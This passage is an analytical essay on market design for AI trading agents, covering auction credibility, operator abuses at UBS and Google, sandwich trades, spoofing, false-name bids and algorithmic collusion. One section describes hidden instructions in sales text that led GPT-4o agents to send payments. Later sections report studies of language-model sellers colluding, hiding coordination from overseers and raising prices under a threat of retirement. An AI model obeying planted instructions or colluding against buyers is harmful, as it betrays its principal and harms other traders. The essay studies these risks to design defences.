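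Suppose two agents bid for one hour of computing time, which their principals value at $10 and $7. In a second-price auction the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so both agents do best by bidding their full values, and the $10 agent should pay $7. Suppose the operator dishonestly charges it $9.90. The winner knows only its own bid, the price and that it won, which is consistent with an honest auction in which another agent bid $9.90. If the operator keeps the payment, it gains $2.90 by cheating, and the two agents can't discover this unless they tell each other what they bid and paid.

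*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an operator that may break its rules in any way that no single bidder could detect. An auction is credible if the operator does at least as well by following the rules. A static auction asks each bidder for one sealed offer, and a strategy-proof auction makes honesty the best strategy whatever the other bidders do. If an auction earns the seller as much as possible on average and charges only the winner, it can be any two of credible, static and strategy-proof, but not all three.

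| Auction | What the winner pays | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | The second-highest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Its own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | The price at which the last rival drops out | No | Yes | Yes |

An agent that pays its own bid can check the price, but it has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to its principal. The price has to depend on the other bids to remove that reason. In a sealed auction, only the operator sees the other bids, so the operator can misstate them.

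An ascending auction avoids the problem by limiting what the operator knows. The operator raises the price in small steps and privately asks each agent whether it is still in. When the $7 agent drops out, the operator could pretend otherwise, but it knows only that the other agent's principal values the hour at more than $7. If values are equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $10, pushing the price to $8 succeeds two times in three and otherwise loses the sale. That brings in $5.33 on average, less than the certain $7. This holds only if the bidding starts at the seller's best minimum price, here $5.

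Akbarpour and Li note that some advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds, which is too fast for several rounds. Most agent markets have more time, and a small program can answer "still in" fifty times in a few seconds. The program has to run on the agent's side, though. If the agent gives the arbiter its limit and asks it to do the bidding, the arbiter again knows every value and can safely take the price to $9.90.

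Posted prices have a similar weakness when the arbiter carries the messages. If a seller asks $6, an arbiter earning a 10% commission could quote the buyer $8 and keep the extra $2. A price signed by the seller would expose this.

Akbarpour and Li cite reports of such abuses in real auctions. A Connecticut auctioneer said his business had charged an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. A trade newsletter reported that some online advertising auctions raised their minimum prices after the bids had come in.

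A first-price auction is credible only if the seller can't change it while it is running. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that no static auction is credible and also maximizes revenue if the seller can manipulate the timing and the minimum price. For example, after opening an $8 bid, the seller could tell a bidder who hasn't bid yet that the minimum is now $8. The ascending auction remains credible, and publicly announcing the minimum price or the timing in advance can make static auctions credible again.

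### UBS's dark pool

The Swiss bank UBS ran the largest dark pool in the US by value traded in the second quarter of 2014. The SEC (2015) found that UBS had not run the pool the way it had told regulators and customers it would. UBS settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Between 2008 and 2011, UBS accepted hundreds of millions of orders priced in fractions of a cent, although it had told the regulator that it accepted only orders priced in whole cents, as US rules require for most shares. Some of these orders came from software faults, but many came from two order types that UBS had created. If the best public bid for a share was $50.00 and the best offer $50.02, one order type let a trader bid $50.002 and buy ahead of everyone bidding $50.00, for an extra fifth of a cent per share.

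UBS promoted this order type almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders. About 8 of the roughly 35 existing subscribers never heard of it. One UBS employee deleted its description from the instructions he sent to a potential subscriber, partly because of an earlier business dispute.

UBS also let customers who paid to use its trading algorithms avoid trading with the fast firms, an option it did not offer or disclose to everyone.

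UBS's leaks were just as serious. The order book was open to 103 employees, most of them IT staff, who neither ran the venue nor checked its compliance. UBS also sent one high-frequency firm a spreadsheet showing which of the firm's thousands of trades had been against retail orders. The employee who proposed sending it understood that the firm wanted to adjust its algorithms to trade with more retail customers.

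A subscriber waiting at $50.00 could at most have noticed that its orders were slow to trade. UBS dropped the order type in March 2011, after SEC examiners found it and raised concerns.

### Google's advertising exchange

Google owns AdX, an exchange that auctions advertising space on websites, and DFP, the ad server software that many publishers use to manage their space. It also owns tools that advertisers use to bid. In April 2025 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and publisher ad servers and had unlawfully tied AdX to DFP.

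One of the practices at issue was "last look", which let Google see the winning rival bid before making its own. Suppose a rival exchange bids $5 for a space that an AdX buyer values at $7. In a sealed auction the buyer might bid $6. With last look the buyer can win at $5.01, and the publisher gets 99 cents less. The rival exchange wins only when no AdX buyer will pay slightly more than the rival's bid, so it tends to win the spaces it has overvalued.

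Google didn't have to invent any bids to do this. An auction that lets the owner's buyers move last can be unfair even if the owner follows every rule, so credibility in Akbarpour and Li's sense would not have protected the publishers.

On 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell either product and ordered changes to its conduct instead. According to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026), Google must offer AdX's real-time bids to rival ad servers and can't use last look for display ads on the open web. Publishers will be able to set different minimum prices for different bidders. AdWords, Google's tool for advertisers, may not discriminate in its bidding (Department of Justice, 2026). A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee the rules, which last six years. Brinkema gave the two sides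 30 days to submit a final judgment, and rivals' damages suits can go ahead.

The judge's reasons were largely practical. There was no obvious buyer, appeals would have delayed any relief for years, and a sale might have hurt small publishers who use DFP for free. The government argued that conduct rules would lead to endless litigation. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) criticises the judge for giving little weight to evidence that Google had replaced abandoned practices with new ones that also favoured it. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission, which fined Google €2.95 billion in 2025 for the same conduct, has said that only selling part of the business would fix the problem.

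The two sides also disagreed about how outsiders should check the auctions. The government wanted Google to publish the code that makes DFP's final choice of winner, and a trustee to have full access to the source code. Google called the publication plan unworkable and offered publishers data on the final choice instead. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court did not order publication. Google must disclose how its auctions work, but publishers can't tell from a description whether the code matches it.

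### Builders who choose the order of trades

On Ethereum, computers called validators take turns adding blocks of transactions, and most let specialised builders assemble the blocks. Because a builder can see many pending trades and controls their order, it can "sandwich" a user's purchase by buying just before it and selling just after.

In the earlier example of a pool with 100 tokens and $1,000, a trader could buy 9.09 tokens for $100. A user who tries to do the same gets fewer if a builder spends $50 first:

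| Step | Dollars in the pool | Tokens in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000.00 | 100.00 |
| Builder pays $50 and gets 4.76 tokens | 1,050.00 | 95.24 |
| User pays $100 and gets 8.28 tokens | 1,150.00 | 86.96 |
| Builder sells its 4.76 tokens for $59.71 | 1,090.29 | 91.72 |

Ignoring fees, the builder makes $9.71 without risk, because all three trades happen in the same block. The user gets 0.81 fewer tokens. A strict limit would have prevented most of the damage. If the user had refused to accept fewer than 9 tokens, the builder could have spent at most $5.28 on its first purchase, for a profit of $1.10.

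A separate trader often finds the opportunity for a sandwich and pays the builder for the right position in the block. Builders bid against one another to have a validator choose their block, and a builder that earns more from sandwiches can bid more. Competition between builders therefore passes much of the money to validators and does little for users. Solvers, by contrast, compete on the price the user gets.

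### When the code and the rules drift apart

An arbiter's code can differ from its rules even if nobody is trying to cheat. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) studies AITRAP, a platform launched in October 2026 where 22 agents, each running a different language model, earn credits for contributing steps of reasoning. The agents made about 96,000 contributions in the first nine days.

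The platform announced a "tenfold" reward for building on a contribution at least four steps deep in a chain. The code paid the 180-credit bonus only if four conditions held. For example, the earlier contribution had to come from another agent, and nobody else could have already built on it. In the largest set of problems, 354 contributions met all four conditions, but only 36 received the bonus.

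Most of the gap came from a further condition in the code, which paid the bonus only after another agent had in turn built on the new contribution. The bonus went to 36 of the 53 contributions that met this condition and to none of the 301 that didn't. Lei and Lei could not fully explain why the other 17 got no bonus, even though the first author built the platform. An agent that believed the announcement would have expected 180 extra credits for each qualifying contribution, but the average payment was about 18.

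The platform's rules page was also out of date. On 21 October the platform raised the rewards for some types of contribution, but five days later the page still listed the old ones. From 28 November the code recorded the same base reward for every type, and the page didn't mention that either.

The study covers one small, new platform, and Lei and Lei saved only part of their data. The first author also has an obvious conflict of interest, although it presumably didn't encourage them to find that the platform's rules were wrong. The study is useful because the rules and the code stopped matching within days, even though the operator had little reason to deceive anyone. An agent that learns from its earnings might eventually adapt, but one that plans from the published rules would keep choosing the wrong work.

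### What each defence leaves open

The available defences cover different failures, so a marketplace will probably need several of them.

| Defence | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the operator from trading | Favouring its owner's trades | Leaks, software errors, cheating to earn higher fees |
| Sealed offers revealed later | Leaks before the deadline, bids invented after seeing the real ones | Planted bids, losing bids that everyone can see afterwards |
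| Ordering rules that anyone can check | Most sandwich trades | Leaving a trade out of the block |
| Proof of correct execution | A price that doesn't follow from the declared offers | Missing or false offers |
| Formal specification of the matching code | Software errors, order types that break the rules | Unfair rules, misconduct outside the code |
| Rival arbiters | Abuses that customers can see | Hidden abuses, smaller pools of offers |

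Separation works best when the operator's fees also don't depend on the price. In the example of the invented bid, an operator that kept the whole price gained $2.90. With a 10% commission it would gain 29 cents, and with a fixed fee it would gain nothing. But even if an operator has no trades of its own, its staff could still leak information, or it could sell information to someone else.

With sealed bids, each agent first sends a coded version of its bid, which commits it to the bid without revealing it. After the deadline the agents reveal their bids, and anyone can check them against the codes. The operator can't invent a $9.90 bid after seeing the $10 one, but it could plant sealed bids in advance at, say, $9 and $11. If the real bids turned out to be $10 and $7, it would reveal the $9 bid, leave the $11 one sealed, and gain $2. Every bid therefore needs a deposit that goes to someone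 other than the operator if the bid stays sealed. A $5 deposit would turn the $2 gain into a $3 loss.

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reviews work showing that auctions like this can be strategy-proof and credible while still earning the most revenue. Akbarpour and Li's result doesn't apply to them because it assumes that the operator talks to each bidder in private, whereas here everyone can see the list of sealed bids. The guarantee holds if extremely high values are rare enough and the allocation problem is simple, for example when each agent wants one of several identical hours. It can fail when agents bid for overlapping bundles.

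Matheus Ferreira and David Parkes proposed an ordering rule for token pools in 2023. When the price is above its level at the start of the block, the next trade must be a sale if one is waiting, and when the price is below that level, the next must be a purchase if one is waiting. In the sandwich example, the builder's $50 purchase raises the price, so its own sale has to come next. That sale returns the pool to its starting state, and the user gets the full 9.09 tokens. Anyone can prove a violation by replaying the block.

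Ferreira and Parkes also proved that no ordering rule can eliminate a builder's risk-free profit in every case. Their own rule guarantees that, for each trade, either the user gets at least the price they would have got by trading alone or the builder gains nothing from including the trade. The builder still decides which trades go into the block, even if the block clears as a batch at one price and the order within it no longer matters.

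### Proof that a rule was followed

Cryptography can let an arbiter prove that a particular program calculated a price from a particular set of offers, without revealing the offers. The proof doesn't show that the set was complete. The arbiter that earns $2 under McAfee's rule by deleting the $8 seller's offer could attach a valid proof that the rule, applied to the other seven offers, gives this result. For agents to catch the deletion, the arbiter would have to publish a coded list of all the offers before calculating the price, so that each agent could check that its own was there. The $8 seller would notice that its offer was missing, but the list wouldn't show whether any of the other offers were fake.

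Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, makes this distinction in a model of a seller's agent that sets a personal price for each buyer. It takes different evidence to show what the principal authorised, what kinds of data the agent used, and whether the agreed code produced the offer. In the simplest version of the model, the coverage of the three kinds of evidence multiplies, so if each covers 90% of what it should, together they cover 73%. None of them shows what the service is worth to the buyer.

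Two agents can follow the same rule and still fail to trade. Suppose a seller's agent estimates that a report is worth $10 to the buyer, and its rule leaves the buyer 20% of that value, so it asks $8. The buyer's agent also insists on keeping 20%, but it estimates the value at $9 and will pay at most $7.20. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule wouldn't close the gap, but evidence supporting its $10 estimate might.

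Xie argues that verification can also give agents more freedom. Principals program strict surplus requirements into their agents when they can't see how the other side works, and may relax these requirements when they can check. But sellers may invest too little in verification, because some of the benefit goes to buyers, who save the cost of checking. Xie doesn't test this theory on market data.

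Checking a delivered job is harder than checking a price. *RAILS* (2026) describes a clearing system for agent commerce in which verifiers judge the work, state how confident they are, and list the evidence they used. The protocol assumes that verifiers report this evidence correctly, and treats those that don't as attackers. A marketplace that uses such a system therefore has to trust its verifiers as well as its arbiter.

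### Writing the rules so that a computer can check them

Formal specification means writing the matching rules in a precise mathematical language so that software can prove statements about every possible sequence of orders, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, propose modelling orders as chemicals in a reaction. Compatible buy and sell orders react to produce a trade, a better offer blocks a worse one from reacting, and unmatched orders stay for the next step.

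Such a model can directly include some requirements, such as that the market never comes to rest with a bid above an ask and that every trade respects the priority rules. Problems such as sniping and front-running depend on how traders respond to the rules, so a proof about the matching code doesn't rule them out. Inverso and colleagues think a formal model can still help show which behaviour the rules make profitable.

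The software firm Aesthetic Integration sent the SEC a white paper about the UBS case. A formal specification could have included a rule that the venue never accepts an order priced in fractions of a cent. A checking program would have immediately found the order at $50.002, along with any software faults that had the same effect. But UBS employees created that order type on purpose, so the check would have helped only if somebody outside the bank had required it and confirmed that the venue was running the checked code. The check would not have addressed the spreadsheet or the 103 employees.

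AITRAP's problem seems a better fit. If its creator had written the reward rules once, in a form that software could turn into both the code and the rules page, the two could hardly have differed. Writing rules this way is much easier for a new marketplace than for an old exchange with many order types.

### One operator or divided powers

Customers could leave an untrustworthy arbiter for another, but only if they know that something is wrong, which many UBS subscribers did not. Rival arbiters also divide the offers. Suppose the $10 and $9 buyers and the $6 and $8 sellers use one arbiter, and the other four traders use a second. At midpoint prices, an hour costs $8.50 at the first and $4.50 at the second, and the total surplus is $11 instead of $14. That is the worst way to split the market evenly. The average surplus over all even splits is $13.17, or 94% of the maximum, if everyone bids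 honestly. Splitting the market also leaves fewer traders at each arbiter, which encourages dishonest bidding.

The best argument for a single operator is that all the offers meet in one place, so the market finds the best set of trades and slow agents don't have to watch several venues. There is also one rulebook to check and one set of records, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. But a single operator has no competitor to restrain it. As the pricing section showed, an operator that sets its rule to maximise its own profit can halve the total surplus without lying.

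Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues against giving one body all the power. A principal authorises its agent to make each deal, but nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of deals. Baronchelli thinks a single sovereign, Thomas Hobbes's cure for disorder, is less likely to emerge than a few platforms that each control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli favours giving different powers to different institutions, as markets do.

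The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a market can keep all the offers in one pool while dividing the operator's powers. One engine can match all the orders while another company moves the money and an outside examiner inspects the code, with none of them allowed to trade. Google, by contrast, owned tools for both buyers and sellers as well as the exchange between them. I find separating these roles within a single pool the most convincing approach, at least for standard goods, because it keeps the larger pool and still gives somebody outside the operator a reason to look for abuses.

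Dividing the powers does make it easier to avoid blame. If an agent buys a faulty report, the marketplace can blame the evaluator that approved it, the evaluator can blame the seller, and the payment service can say it only moved the money. Baronchelli suggests asking whether a person harmed by what many agents did together can reach someone with the authority to put it right. UBS's subscribers had the SEC, but it acted years after the practices began. Publishers had the courts, but the ruling on remedies came more than three and a half years after the US government sued Google in January 2023. The user who lost 0.81 tokens in the sandwich has nobody to turn to, because the blockchain doesn't guarantee any particular order of trades.

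For purchases of a few cents or dollars, a remedy that takes years is useless. A marketplace could instead name one party that has to refund the buyer immediately and then recover the money from whichever institution was at fault.

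## Guarding against manipulation and collusion

Even if the arbiter is honest, traders can cheat, either alone or together. In manipulation, one trader gives others a false impression, for example of demand that doesn't exist, and profits when they act on it. In collusion, several traders keep the price away from the competitive level, though all their offers may be genuine.

Manipulation and collusion look different in trading records. A manipulated price usually jumps and then falls back although supply and demand haven't changed, and one account profits from the jump. When sellers collude, prices stay well above cost, rivals' prices hardly differ, and no single order looks odd. Scarcity can produce the same pattern, so high prices alone don't prove collusion.

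### Orders meant to be cancelled

Spoofing means placing offers that the trader intends to cancel before anyone accepts them. Suppose the best bid in an order book for computing time is $6.49 and the best ask is $6.51. An agent with 100 hours to sell posts bids for 3,000 hours at $6.48. Other agents think the price is about to rise and raise their own bids to $6.56. The agent sells its 100 hours at $6.56, cancels the 3,000-hour bid, and receives $7 more than it would have by selling at $6.49. The price then drifts back to about $6.50, and the buyers have overpaid.

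One sign of spoofing is that large orders on one side of the book are repeatedly cancelled just after small trades on the other side. The US banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010, and in 2020 its futures regulator ordered JPMorgan to pay $920 million over spoofing in metals and Treasury futures. The ban depends on an intent to cancel the orders, which is hard to establish for an agent that has merely learned that the sequence is profitable. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that agents trained to maximise a reward may pick up manipulative tactics.

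Order books are the most exposed to manipulation because they display offers that their owners can still withdraw. A batch auction with sealed offers hides each agent's offers, so they can't mislead the others. Stock exchanges that publish a provisional price while collecting orders bring back some of this weakness, which is a good reason to freeze the list of orders before clearing, as Euronext does. Some exchanges also stop collecting orders at a random moment, so nobody can be sure of cancelling in time.

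Order books usually defend against spoofing by limiting cancellation. They set a minimum time that an offer must stand, or charge a fee to traders who cancel far more than they trade. If the 3,000-hour bid had to stand for ten seconds, other agents could accept it, and the spoofer would owe $19,440 for hours it doesn't want. But a market maker would also have to leave its $6.51 offer open for ten seconds after a data centre fails, which would make sniping worse. Sealed batches avoid this conflict because other traders can't see the offers, so withdrawing one doesn't mislead them.

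### Pushing the price in a thin auction

The eight-trader batch auction cleared at $6.50. If an outsider adds a bid of $12 for one hour, the arbiter matches the $12, $10 and $9 bids with the three cheapest sellers. Any price between $7 and $8 would now clear the market, and the midpoint is $7.50. The outsider pays $7.50 for an hour it won't use, which makes sense only if it profits elsewhere. For example, it might hold a contract that pays the clearing price minus $6.50 on each of 50 hours. It then collects $50 and is $42.50 ahead. The $7 buyer loses its hour, and the surplus falls from $14 to $7.

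Thin batch auctions are especially vulnerable because one order can change the price of every trade. With 400 traders on each side and the same range of values, the $12 bid would move the price by less than a cent, and moving it by $1 would take orders for about 150 extra hours. In an order book, the bid would buy one hour at the best open ask without changing the price of the other trades. But a contract tied to the last trade's price would still be easy to exploit.

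A deposit makes the bid binding, so the outsider can't refuse to pay for the hour after the price has moved. A contract can also use the average price of ten auctions, so that moving the price in one of them earns the outsider $5 but costs $7.50. To find past attempts, an arbiter can look for auctions whose price was out of line with the next one's and check whether the buyer responsible used what it bought.

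### One owner posing as many agents

Creating a new agent costs almost nothing, and extra identities help a manipulator most under the rules economists like best. Suppose two hours are for sale under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which charges each winner the amount its presence costs the other bidders. One buyer needs both hours together and values the pair at $10. Another values each hour at $4, so it would lose if it bid honestly. But if it enters as two agents that each bid $10 for one hour, both agents win. If either agent left, the highest total the others could reach with their bids would still be $10, so the rule charges each agent nothing. The second buyer gets hours worth $8 to it for free, and the first buyer, who values them at $10, gets nothing.

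A single bidder can pose as several by submitting bids under different names. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues called these false-name bids and proved in 2004 that no auction for bundles of goods can be both immune to them and always efficient.

McAfee's rule has a similar weakness. In the eight-trader market, it averages the excluded $5 bid and $8 ask to get $6.50. If the $7 buyer also enters a fake seller that asks $7.10, the average falls to $6.05 and the buyer saves 45 cents. The fake offer is too high to trade, so the buyer never has to deliver anything. Requiring a deposit doesn't help, because losing bidders and sellers get theirs back.

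Trading under extra identities brings little advantage under a posted price unless the seller limits each customer to one item. In an order book, extra identities don't get a trader a better price, but they let whoever controls them trade with itself to fake a price or make the market look busy.

The main defence is an identity check that ties every agent to its principal, so that the arbiter can treat all of a principal's agents as one bidder. The check reduces the agents' privacy somewhat, and a determined principal can still evade it by using friends or shell companies. The records contain some clues to such evasion, such as agents that draw money from the same wallet or never bid against each other.

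### Instructions hidden in sales messages

A seller can also write text meant to control the buyer's agent. For example, the seller might include a line in a product description, invisible to people, telling any agent that the buyer has already approved the price. In the Magentic Marketplace trials, GPT-4o sent all its payments to businesses that planted strong instructions of this kind, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them.

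*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three studies of manipulation aimed at agents that trade shares. The first altered one day's headlines with hidden text and look-alike letters, and the agents' annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.7. In the second, 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. In the third, a rival changed how market data was presented but not the numbers, and the agent's pricing shifted.

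Direct bargaining is the design most exposed to manipulation because it runs on free text. Posted prices are also exposed if the agent reads the seller's description. An auction that accepts only a price and a quantity leaves almost no room for hidden instructions. For bespoke goods, a marketplace can get some of this protection by putting every seller's offer into the same form before the buyer's agent sees it, though some detail is lost. A spending limit is safest in the payment system, outside the language model, where no message can raise it.

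Ren and colleagues also point out that a false belief can stay in an agent's memory and affect its orders days later. They suggest rerunning a suspicious decision with and without the doubtful input, such as a message. If the agent buys only when it has read the message, the message probably caused the purchase.

### What keeps a cartel together

Sellers can sustain collusion only if undercutting each other earns them less than keeping the price high. Suppose an hour of computing time costs each of two providers $4 to supply, and ten buyers a day will each pay up to $8 for one hour. If both providers charge $8, each sells five hours and makes a profit of $20 a day. If one drops its price to $7.90, it sells all ten hours and makes $39. It would undercut every day if its rival never reacted. But if the rival responds by charging $5 for two days and the cheater has to match, the cheater makes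 39 + 5 + 5 = $49 over three days, compared with $60 from staying at $8.

Economists define a cartel by the threat of punishment, not by high prices alone. Without that threat, high prices may come from agents that have misread their market, in which case the remedy is better information or training.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple programs can learn to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running score for each possible price in each situation and gradually settles on the prices with the highest scores. Two of these programs set prices against each other without communicating. They learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a price cut with cuts of their own before returning to the higher price.

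Pricing programs took around 1.5 million rounds to learn to collude, according to *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026). Agents that changed their prices once a minute would need almost three years. When other researchers paired programs that had trained with different partners, collusion faded at first but could return after about 40,000 rounds, or four weeks at the same pace.

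Luo and colleagues let each seller choose a trained starting policy and a way of adapting it, and looked for combinations from which neither seller would want to switch. When both sellers had the same costs, at least one such combination led to collusion for each type of agent they tested, including language models. Collusion was much weaker when costs differed. This is mildly reassuring because real sellers rarely have identical costs, although agents that resell computing time from the same cloud provider might. Collusion also weakened among the Q-learners when the game was shorter.

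### Language-model sellers in a double auction

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a market for metal with five buyers and five sellers, all run by language models. Every seller had a cost of $80 and every buyer a value of $100. In each of 30 rounds, each agent could make one offer, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, setting each trade's price at the average of the two. The paper takes $90 as the competitive price. The table shows results for sellers running on GPT-4.1.

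| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't message each other | $87.71 | $613 |
| Sellers can message each other | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer that punishes collusion | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with a threat from the boss to retire agents that earn low margins | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and threat | $96.16 | $450 |

With messages, the sellers' plans mentioned coordination more often and their asking prices moved closer together. But the effect on trade prices was small enough to be due to chance, and the sellers earned less because buyers often refused. Dividing the profits by the average margins suggests roughly 80 trades without messages and 40 with them, out of a possible 150. Each missed trade lost $20 of surplus.

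The threat from the boss had a much clearer effect, and the overseer did nothing to undo it. A principal who tells an agent to protect margins at all costs may therefore do more harm than a chat channel between sellers. Whether this was collusion is less clear. Any price between $80 and $100 clears this market, and $90 is only the midpoint, so five sellers who each bargained hard on their own could have ended up at $96. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that possibility.

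The choice of model also mattered. In a separate comparison, the average trade price was $91.44 for sellers running on GPT-4.1, $88.63 for sellers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 for a mixed group, which earned the most. These models are old by now, so the pattern is more useful than the exact prices.

### What training teaches pricing agents

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test directly for the threat of retaliation. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round, and compare its rival's next price in the two markets. If both agents charge $1.81 and one is forced down to $1.63, a rival that punishes or matches the cut will lower its price in the copy but stay at $1.81 in the original.

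They used reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for profitable choices, to train small language models (mostly Qwen3-0.6B) in a market like Calvano's, where each unit costs $1. The competitive price is $1.47, and a monopolist would charge about $1.92. After training, each agent played against a copy of itself.

| Opponent in training | Price afterwards | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
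|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About $1.50 | None | Neither clearly pays nor loses |
| A rival that copies the agent's last price | $2 | None | Yes |
| A rival that often undercuts | $2 | Matches the cut in full | No, in four of nine training runs |

Both pairs that charge $2 earn about 50% more than they would under competition, and nobody could distinguish the pairs by their prices alone. The first pair's $2 price would collapse as soon as one agent tried a lower one. Only the second pair is a cartel, and it is a weak one because price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

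None of the language models discovered a real price war, because they almost never tried one. A price war would have worked better against the rival that undercuts. Q-learning programs discovered price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the language models learned them, but used them mostly in situations like those where they had been forced.

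Tran and Yu also tested models that had received no market training. Of nine pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 responded to price cuts strongly enough to count as punishment. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit, 14% above the competitive level, could have been due to chance. GPT-5.2 was also the only large commercial model run at high reasoning effort, so stronger models may be better at colluding. Tran and Yu caution that the memory files it used could also explain the difference.

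The agents' messages were a poor guide to their behavior. One model's trading agents proposed acting together in about 80% of their messages, but none of them threatened anyone or responded when another agent didn't go along. Agents can also hide coordination from whoever reads their messages, so an arbiter shouldn't rely on the messages to detect it.

These results partly conflict with earlier work. Sara Fish and colleagues found that language-model sellers kept prices 30% to 40% above the competitive level, according to Agrawal and colleagues, and that each seller's price followed its rival's. Tran and Yu repeated the setup with three different models. Two priced near the competitive level, while GPT-5.2's prices varied widely between sessions and averaged above the monopoly level. Tran and Yu also found that an agent told to care only about the current round followed its rival's price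 in the same way, though it had no reason to punish anyone. The high prices Fish's team found may well be real for the models it used, but the evidence that a threat of punishment supported them is weak.

### High prices that nobody enforces

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, describes two ways trading agents can reach collusive profits. The paper studies traders who know what an asset is worth and profit by buying it for less. Every order moves the price against them, so the group earns most if each trader orders only a little.

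Traders can sustain collusion through punishment. If prices contain little random noise, they can tell when somebody has ordered too much, and they respond with larger orders. When prices are noisy, collusion can also arise without any threat. A learning program sometimes places a large order just as random trades push the price up, records a loss and stops trying large orders, even if they would be profitable on average. Small orders never lose enough for the program to give them up, so everyone ends up trading cautiously.

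Tran and Yu clearly reproduced the second route. Their Q-learning traders went 86% of the way from competitive to cartel-like trading, although no rival reacted to a larger order and placing one would have been profitable. For the first route, they found only a weak reaction, which was not enough to make larger orders unprofitable. A program that also calculated what its other possible orders would have earned did not develop the bias.

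Foscari and colleagues found another way prices can rise without a threat. In their model, a market maker and a trader each hold some of an asset and value it at the market price. If each has 100 tokens at $10 and the trader buys one for $10.10, the price rises to $10.10 and each portfolio gains $10 on paper, although the tokens' real value has not changed. Both therefore do better in a market where purchases push the price up more than sales pull it down.

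If *u* is the proportional rise after a purchase, *d* the fall after a sale and φ the share of trades that are purchases, the gap between the price and the real value grows on average whenever

φ × ln(1 + *u*) + (1 − φ) × ln(1 − *d*) > 0

If there are as many purchases as sales, *u* is 2% and *d* is 1%, the left side is about 0.0049 per trade, and after 100 trades the price would typically be around 63% too high. Foscari and colleagues prove that agents can reach this region without communicating, through a common learning method that repeatedly adjusts each agent's settings in the direction that raises its wealth.

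The model bans borrowing tokens to sell them, so the proof leaves out traders who could bet against the inflated price. Such traders would probably limit the effect in a large market. In a new token market with few participants, a simpler precaution is to judge agents by the cash they realise rather than the paper value of their holdings.

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, report competition without collusion. They trained one market maker in a simulated market that a hostile program made increasingly difficult, then trained three others to compete with it. The first was rewarded only for its own profit, the second for the original market maker's losses, and the third could combine the two aims. The second took much of the trade and narrowed spreads. Even when trading alone, the profit-seeking competitor quoted a spread of 4.19,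 compared with 4.96 for the original market maker.

That result offers limited reassurance because the original market maker's strategy was fixed while its competitors trained, so it could not learn to punish them or cooperate with them. Also, few principals would reward an agent for making a rival lose money. Collusion was more likely in the studies where both sides could learn from each other over many rounds, as agents in a permanent marketplace would.

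### How the rules change collusion

An arbiter can make collusion harder by choosing a second-price auction instead of a first-price one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz let Q-learning programs bid against each other repeatedly. Bids settled well below the item's value in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions. In a first-price auction, the best response to a rival's $2 bid is to bid just above $2, so after a period of experimenting the programs easily return to low bids together. In a second-price auction, a program that bids its full value of $10 against $2 still pays only $2, so it gains nothing by bidding lower.

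Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions more competitive. A program can use that number to work out what it would have earned from bids it didn't make, which is similar to the correction that removed the bias among the trading programs.

When agents make an explicit deal, the ranking of first-price and second-price auctions reverses, as the economist Marc Robinson showed in 1985. Suppose two agents' principals value an hour at $10 and $9, and the $9 agent promises to stay out. In a second-price auction, the $10 agent bids $10 and pays nothing, and the $9 agent could break its promise only by bidding more than $10 and losing money. In a first-price auction, the $10 agent has to bid low, say $1, to gain from the deal, so the $9 agent can bid $1.10 and gain $7.90. An arbiter that suspects its bidders of talking to each other should therefore lean towards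 first-price auctions, in which it also can't invent bids itself.

The rules of a marketplace with posted prices matter as well. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest, 2023) studied rules that show customers the cheaper sellers more prominently. In its simulations with Q-learning sellers, getting the full benefit could require rules that also took sellers' past behaviour into account. For example, a seller that cuts its price could keep the best position for a while, even if a rival then slightly undercuts it. In the $8 example, the provider that cheated would keep selling most of the hours, and its rival would have to cut its price much further to punish it.

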